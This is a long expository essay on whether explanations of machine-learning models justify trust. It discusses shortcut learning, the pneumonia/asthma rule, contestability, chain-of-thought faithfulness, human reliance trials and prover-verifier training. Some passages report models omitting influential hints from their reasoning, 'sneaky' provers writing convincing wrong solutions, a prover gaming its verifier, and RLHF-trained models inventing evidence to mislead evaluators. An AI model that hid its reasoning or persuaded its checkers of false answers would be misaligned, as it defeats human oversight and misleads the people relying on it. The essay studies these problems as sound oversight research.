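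A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would settle the question, but we have assumed that none turns up. Researchers would have to create such a case, for example by editing signs of disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or look for a ward that positions all patients the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the ward that they can't get from the model's record or its explanation.

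In the last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut. Two such models can still work differently inside, just as one calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table. Suppose one model works the way the disease does and the other does not, and each has a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has the first model and takes its explanation as a description of the disease will believe something true, but only by luck, because a colleague with the second model would have the same grounds for believing something false.

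One reply is to allow only models whose structure matches the known causes. A concept bottleneck, for instance, could force a network to base its diagnosis on medically relevant signs. Oh and Jin agree that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world, but point out that the designers built that structure in beforehand. The constraint also applies only to the steps it specifies. A network forced to use the blurred edge of a lung may still compute "blurred" in a way that doesn't correspond to anything in the body.

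Oh and Jin accept that a good track record can justify believing a prediction even if nobody knows how the model works. They reject a *how-actually* claim, which states how the world in fact produces an outcome, when its only support is a reliable model and a faithful explanation. A *how-possibly* claim states how the world might produce the outcome. To count as a serious hypothesis, even this needs some outside support, such as an existing theory, evidence from a better understood system or a feasible test. For example, the study that taught ophthalmologists to tell male from female eyes tested ideas drawn from its network on new photographs.

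### When other evidence links the model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can understand a phenomenon through a model whose inner workings they don't understand. Sullivan says the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The case for relying on explanations is stronger once such evidence exists.

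Sullivan starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of different races, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated even though the coins represent people who would accept being in the minority. At first the model showed only how segregation could arise. Years later, studies of real neighbourhoods provided limited evidence that such preferences do contribute to it. That evidence improved people's understanding of segregation, whereas learning which programming language someone had used to run the model would not have.

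Sullivan then compares three equally opaque deep networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records, but it was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had many tests does little to predict who will develop it. The network may therefore have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as diseases, and its link to the causes of disease is uncertain.

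The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs per person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence orientation, but they noted that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and how people pose for profile pictures. The network's accuracy shows that such photographs contain information about orientation, but not what causes orientation.

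Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. According to Jensen, a machine-learning model is already grounded in evidence, because it has found real dependencies in data. The remaining uncertainty, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty", is about which causes produce those dependencies. That describes the water heater well, since nobody doubts that the light predicts hot water. In practice, the two diagnoses lead to similar advice, to study the phenomenon as well as the model.

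I think looking inside a model can still be useful, despite Sullivan's examples. We can see that the orientation network is poor evidence about hormones partly because someone found out which features it used. Sullivan also allows for this use. If a map of influential regions shows that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, people can rule out the network.

### Explanations as a reason for distrust

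The best-known example of an explanation that made users lose trust in a model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight.

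The project also tested a less accurate program that produced readable rules. According to one of its rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. A hospital that sent them home because of this rule would have put them in danger.

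Some invented numbers show how the rule could be both accurate and dangerous. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma died after intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients, and that 20% of those with asthma would have died at home. Then

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.20$$

A prediction of 5% is the correct answer to the first question, but the hospital needs the answer to the second. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5%, because those patients also received intensive care. People could find this problem by reading the rule, but not by looking at the accuracy figures.

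Doctors recognised the problem with the rule only because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. No one demonstrated that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers inferred it because the rule program had found it in the data and logistic regression had learned it too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without that feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not know what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially intensive care and so would look safe to send home.

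Their caution later turned out to be reasonable. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It computes a risk score as

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw those that seem wrong. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern, but it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule program of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those problems at the time.

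Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chest pain had also received earlier or more intensive care, but wanted someone to investigate before changing the model. A pattern that looks wrong to a doctor could be an error or a discovery, and the model's curve would look the same either way.

Explanations are therefore more useful for undermining trust than for establishing it. If a prediction depends on a marker at the edge of the image, we can expect it to fail when the marker appears without the disease, or the disease without the marker. If it depends on the lungs, the network could still be misclassifying what they show. Finding that a prediction depends on the marker doesn't show that it is false, since the patient may still have COVID-19, but the doctor then needs another reason to believe it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote 2026)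 reports that some philosophers consider explanations only a sanity check for such failures, which they think developers can catch more efficiently by cleaning the data or detecting unusual inputs.

### Causes and reasons

People affected by a decision often want a justification more than a prediction they can believe. Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) gives the example of a bank's system that rejects a credit card application. When the applicant asks why, a list of the causes that produced the output would not be a satisfactory answer.

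The cause of a model's output can differ from the reasons that would justify it. Suppose the bank's model rejected someone because of their postcode. A faithful explanation would identify the postcode as the cause, but living there may be no good reason to refuse credit. The same applicant might also have three unpaid loans that the model ignored. The bank would then have a good reason for the rejection, even though the loans played no part in producing it. We could learn about the postcode's role from a complete trace of the model's computation, but we would need the bank's lending rules and the applicant's records to judge whether the rejection was justified.

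Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity according to who lacks the knowledge needed for a justification:

- *Shallow* opacity affects only the applicant. The bank knows its reasons, or could find them out, but doesn't share them.
- *Standard* opacity affects the experts too, because they cannot tell how a trained network reached its output.
- *Deep* opacity concerns what people might learn from a set of data in future. Nobody can know this in advance, because it depends on methods and other datasets that may not exist yet.

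A bank can end shallow opacity by answering the applicant's question, without interpretability tools. Those tools address standard opacity, but they can't remove deep opacity, because even a perfect explanation of a current model does not show what a future model might infer. For example, a record of someone's nationality may look harmless, but it could identify them if another dataset shows that only one person of that nationality lives in the area. Müller concludes that people cannot give properly informed consent to such uses of their data.

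### Using an explanation to contest a decision

Even if an explanation doesn't justify a decision, it may help someone challenge that decision. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person affected receives information that they can use as grounds to demand that it be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

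Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have received the loan if you earned $5,000 more". A program can find such changes by trying different inputs, without access to the model's activations. Developers mostly use these explanations for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time, so they should mention something the applicant can change. Someone who suspects discrimination instead wants to know what would have happened if they had been of a different race or sex.

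Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview either with another year of experience or if he had been white, and an employer could disclose only the first fact. Testing each characteristic separately can miss discrimination, because a model that rejects a black woman might also reject her as a white woman or a black man, but accept her as a white man. With $n$ suspect characteristics that have one alternative each, a full check requires $2^n - 1$ comparisons, or 1,023 for ten characteristics.

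Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. They cite the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and did not get low-skilled service jobs after employers used a personality test to filter applicants. Behm could have asked whether a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his condition had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work, and his previous job reports could have helped with the second point. The limit is a compromise, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or extract private information from it.

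Some errors are easier to find by checking the data than by explaining the output. Aisha, an invented applicant in the paper, is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong figure for her debts. She might notice the mistake if the bank happened to tell her what ratio of debt to income would have been low enough. But it would be simpler for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

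In another of their invented cases, a model that is 95% accurate predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the explanation to argue that he is probably among the 5% of people for whom the model is wrong.

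I think this argument justifies a review but doesn't yet show that the prediction is false. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may be at high risk for a different reason. The explanation and his medical history together show that the pattern the model relied on doesn't apply to him. A doctor would have to examine him to find out whether he is at risk.

### Written reasoning as a report and as an argument

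Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader can treat that text as a report of how the model reached its answer, though the report may be unfaithful. The reader can also treat the text as an argument about the subject and assess it on its merits, even if it is unfaithful as a report.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime and adds that a professor thinks it isn't. The model replies that 391 is 17 × 23 and therefore not prime. Perhaps the professor's opinion determined the answer and the model found the factors afterwards. The reply would then be an unfaithful report of how the model reached its answer, because it leaves out the professor's opinion, but anyone can multiply 17 by 23 and see that the answer is right. Conversely, if a model stated accurately that it had answered from memory, the report would be faithful but would give no argument for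 the answer.

Researchers measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the model follows it, and counting how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models. The paper suggests that rewarding models according to fixed rules during training may cause this difference.

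Even models that acknowledge the hints more often do not always do so. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a higher figure, 69.7% across all the models it tested, so their reasoning was unfaithful in roughly three cases out of ten.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. *Lie to Me* obtained 69.7% when Claude Sonnet judged the texts, but 82.6% with a method that combined keyword searches and another language model. For hints that could lead a model to agree with someone, the two methods' results differed by 43 percentage points. Some of the difference between 39% and 69.7% may therefore come from the counting method rather than from the models. Even a text that acknowledges a hint may be inaccurate, since it can mention the professor and still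 misdescribe how much the professor's opinion mattered.

Whether a reader learns what influenced an output can also depend on which text they read. Some models write a long passage of reasoning and then a separate, shorter answer for the user. *Lie to Me* found that models often acknowledged a hint in the reasoning but left it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap by searching each text for words related to the hint. It also cites research in which probes on activations showed that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

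An unfaithful report matters less when the reader can check the argument without it. When Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer of 491 and did not mention the rigged calculator's 492, anyone could confirm the answer by redoing the calculation. A medical argument is harder to check. If a model writes that a patient has fluid around the lungs because the lower edge of one lung is blurred, a radiologist can look at the edge, but other conditions can blur it too. A reader who cannot interpret the scan has to rely on the model's description of it, so the model's track record matters more than the quality of its argument.

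An argument can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a scan shows ten relevant findings, three that suggest a disease and seven that count against it. A model that diagnoses the disease because of a hint might mention only the three. A doctor who checks them will find that the model described each one correctly. To find the other seven, the doctor has to examine the scan, or at least ask another reader who has seen neither the hint nor the model's answer.

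## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A doctor may check every sentence of a model's argument and still accept a wrong diagnosis. To measure how often people make such mistakes, researchers give them a model's advice and show only some of them an explanation. In the trials below, people see the model's answer while deciding whether to accept it, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to solve new puzzles alone afterwards.

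Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people rely on a model appropriately only if they avoid both. A trial should therefore report how people do when the model is right and when it is wrong, because overall accuracy mixes the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = a \, p_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, p_{\text{wrong}}$$

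Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, and $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of correct human decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong. Suppose $a$ is 0.84, and explanations raise $p_{\text{right}}$ from 0.95 to 0.97 but lower $p_{\text{wrong}}$ from 0.50 to 0.40. Overall accuracy stays at about 88%, although people now miss more of the model's errors.

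### Beer reviews and law-school questions

By 2020 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these experiments the model alone did better than the people it helped. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. People could have improved by following the model more often, even if they couldn't recognise its errors.

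Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 crowd workers either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential phrases, and for the law-school questions it was a short argument adapted from a preparation book.

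On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

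For book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people working alone judged these reviews correctly, so the model's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary of it. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by showing people the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who rejects the model's answer still has to find a better one. Replacing the phrases the model highlighted with phrases chosen by an expert did not help significantly either, so poor highlighting was probably not the main problem.

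### Clinicians

Wrong advice can mislead specialists even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

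| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, and mammograms that come with wrong suggestions might also be harder to read. But the gap is large, and it was smaller but still present among more experienced readers.

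Adding a picture of what influenced the model does not appear to remove the problem. The 2025 paper *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* compared people's readings of medical images before and after they saw the AI's decision and a heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced that decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Everyone in this comparison saw both the decision and the heatmap, so it doesn't show how much the heatmap contributed.

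*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a similar gap among clinicians diagnosing autism in children. They were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Clinicians also reported more confidence when the software was active, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy.

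A review of such studies, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, examined four commonly studied factors: the clinician's expertise and attitude to AI, whether the AI gives an explanation, and whether it is right. The clinician's attitude and the AI's correctness had the most consistent effects. Only five of the reviewed studies measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is often unclear why a clinician did better or worse with an AI's help.

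### Richer advice and fluent explanations

If better explanations helped people recognise errors, people would follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice that was right in 75% of trials. Between the first and last versions of the interface, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

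With the formula above, overall accuracy rises from 61.8% to 66.9% with the richer interface, which is still below the 75% people would have reached by always following the model. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right less than about 47% of the time, the richer interface would make their decisions less accurate.

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people given ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when the answer was wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research that separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whereas sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

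People can still learn from a model's record how far to trust it. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants found out the right answer after each piece of advice and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. However, they showed no sign of recognising wrong advice from its content. Outside the laboratory, someone who takes a model's advice on diet or a career may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never find out.

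### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either believe the answer or solve the maze. If the model draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are quick to check but may take an enormous search to find.

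A highlighted region on an X-ray can show that a model relies on a shortcut, as it did with the COVID-19 networks. But if the region covers the lower edge of a lung, the doctor still has to decide whether that edge shows fluid.

Whether an explanation lets people check an answer depends on the question as well as the format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but a highlighted sentence of praise doesn't confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. The drawn route can confirm that the maze has a solution. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another route. If the model instead claims that one of three exits is the closest, a route to that exit is little help unless the person can compare it with the shortest routes to the other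 two.

If checking is perfect, a person can benefit from a model that is usually wrong. Someone who accepts every correct answer and works out the rest alone has an expected accuracy of

$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ is the person's accuracy alone. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a model that is right only 10% of the time, and together they reach 82%. The formula assumes that the person does equally well on the cases the model gets wrong, and it ignores the time spent checking.

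The explanation doesn't have to be faithful for this to work. A person can check a drawn route even if the model guessed the answer first, just as they can check the factors of 391.

### Evidence for and against the thesis

Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies and recorded whether people and a model together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where the explanations let people verify the model's answer. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even without explanations, when people saw only the model's answer and confidence.

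This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. For questions about long texts, for instance, they counted a fixed written argument as impossible to verify but an interactive one as verifiable. A stricter test would have independent judges sort the explanations before anyone ran the trial.

Several later findings fit the thesis. Sources, which let people look up a claim, helped them reject wrong answers, while explanations that didn't let them do this mainly increased reliance on the AI. A heatmap doesn't let people verify the answer, and those who saw one still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

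Two other findings are harder to explain this way. People who saw the highlights on book reviews caught more of the model's errors, even though the highlights did not verify anything. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which questions that prompted people to think about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims, though such questions contain no evidence for the answer. In both cases, people may already have known enough to find the error and only needed a reason to look for it.

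An explanation's benefit may also depend on how much effort people want to spend. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation that shows 90% of the route through a maze could still save enough work to be useful. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of overreliance. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it is sensible to follow the model even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. But someone who goes only by the model's record can't do better than the model alone. To do better, the person needs information about the case at hand, which a checkable explanation can supply.

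### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It solved many more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually hard to understand. People who checked them in limited time made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

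The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training computation judges them. The method aims at two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no similar prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Each round of training has three steps:

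1. The verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewards the helpful role for convincing correct solutions and the sneaky role for convincing wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

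The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of a good solution. If confidently worded wrong solutions fool the verifier in one round, it learns from them in the next.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on $s$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

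The helpful prover is meant to give correct answers and the sneaky prover wrong ones. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions, and the verifier scores them 5, 4 and 0, for an average of 3. If the first is correct, it gets a reward of 2, which is its score minus the average. If the second is wrong, it gets −1. The third also gets −1, even if it is correct, because the verifier gave it a low score.

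Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the solutions degenerated into repetition. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

### How well people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave the solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one and did not find out whether they were right. Excluding four participants who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they could judge these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

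The method produced only about half the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. A later paper reports that the model solved roughly 60% of problems with the method and 80% when trained for correct answers alone.

The sneaky solutions show how clear prose can make an error easy to miss. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checks only the multiplications will miss the mistake.

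In a pilot study, people seemed to find sneaky solutions harder to detect in later rounds, but the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the difficulty. The main result is more reliable because the researchers mixed solutions from different stages of training. However, it covers only easy mathematics, where everyone agrees on the answer and the developers know it in advance.

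### Successors to the game

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver's solutions were correct on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated ones on 56.9%. Their version of the original prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, possibly in part because its prover had to write its proof without reasoning first.

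Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it doesn't describe how the solver reached that answer. By this measure, 99.8% of translations were faithful. When the solver is wrong, the translator must therefore write up a wrong solution, and training penalises the translator if that solution is unusually convincing. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

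Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful the reasoning of 12 open models is to weaker ones in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave two small models successively longer parts of 84,396 written solutions and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first, so the paper's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong. Also, a person wouldn't necessarily notice an error in a solution that helps a small model finish a problem.

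Other work lets the checker question the model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for checking a model's answers when nobody knows whether the model is trustworthy. It relies on the ability of whoever runs the model to return it to an earlier state and question it again from there. In the paper's example, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken.

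In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks the model's claims and may make mistakes. The guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10% in each round, a false claim passes one round at most 30% of the time and all three of three rounds at most 2.7% of the time. These bounds hold only if both rates stay within their limits whatever the model has already said, since its answers can steer the person towards easier questions. A program can check a formal proof without such mistakes, but few medical or legal claims come with a formal proof.

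### Convincing but wrong

Training a model to convince a checker can reward persuasion instead of truth. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. With enough training, the prover often learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and they stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They could detect the problem because they had the correct answers.

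Human approval can have the same effect. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's judgement. A model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

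After RLHF with a reward model built for this task, the model was barely more accurate, but people approved of its answers more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Evaluators reported that the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

The evaluators had the passage, so they could in principle have checked every answer. This was not enough when they had only three minutes and the model's argument drew their attention to the wrong evidence. They might have done better with more time. The study also used small models from 2023.

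Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where students could spend up to ten minutes running the model's code. The students typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, although a correct program had to pass about 34. After training, the students accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. A probing method that had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs detected these unintended errors no better than chance.

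## What can justify a conclusion that nobody can trace through the model?

The students who accepted a model's wrong programs could have caught the errors with a full set of tests, no matter how convincing the code looked. Someone who can't follow how a model reached a conclusion can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own explanation. This evidence may be the model's past results, a proof that a machine can check, an experiment, or other methods that reach the same answer.

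### Past results

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. The rival view is that justification comes from showing how the algorithm got from input to output. Durán means "reliable" as a tendency, which covers what the algorithm would do in cases nobody has run. A good track record is evidence of that tendency, but so are other things, which Durán calls reliability indicators and sorts into three types:

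- *Technical performance* includes accuracy on test data, the handling of errors and the past success of the methods used. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did badly on this count. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, and it gave patients overdoses.
- *Scientific practice* concerns whether the algorithm's categories and assumptions fit what experts know about the subject.
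- *Social construction of reliability* covers how other researchers debate, replicate and accept or reject the results.

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 40% of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán takes the network's AUC of 0.954 to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, although accuracy can be lower than AUC. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network has no information about.

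This is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition, since a network that is right 95% of the time produces true outputs most of the time. A simpler objection is that the test did not resemble real use. Suppose the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and that 1 person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. Expert knowledge also helps in judging untested cases. There is no known link between faces and crime, so there is little reason to expect the network to do as well on photographs from another source.

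Durán does not say how much weight to give each indicator or what to do when they conflict. Two people could therefore agree on all the indicators for a medical program and still disagree about whether to trust it.

Duede's argument, as Huang and Grote present it, is simpler. Developers estimate a model's future error rate from its errors on test cases. The estimate is good if there are enough test cases and they come from the same distribution as future cases. This reasoning doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so the model's opacity makes no difference to whether people may rely on it.

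### What 300 correct answers show

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for a test in which a model makes no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 cases, $p$ is about 1%. A model with an error rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

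The rule holds only for cases of the same kind as those in the test. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Some of the mismatch may reflect differences in local practice rather than errors, but the American results still poorly predicted how the program would do elsewhere. Doboszewski and Elder describe a more extreme case from cosmology. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. When researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, it could not estimate the density at all.

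Even a test that resembles real use can miss rare failures. Suppose 1 patient in 500 has an implant that always makes the X-ray network give the wrong answer. A random sample of 300 patients has a 55% chance of including none of them. The network could then get a perfect score. The rule of three would correctly put its overall error rate below 1%, but the network would be wrong about every patient with the implant.

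Duede could correctly reply that these cases violate the conditions of the argument or, with the implant, concern individual patients rather than the overall rate, but somebody still has to judge whether the conditions hold. According to Nguyen, the known regularities of deep learning typically apply only within closely related settings, whereas the theory of gravity that works on the Earth's surface also works for the Moon. A hospital with new scanners has no comparable theory of its network. It can run a new test, or it can try to find out which features of the scan the network uses and whether the new scanners change them. Opacity therefore makes it harder to know which settings the network's record applies to, though it doesn't undermine the record itself.

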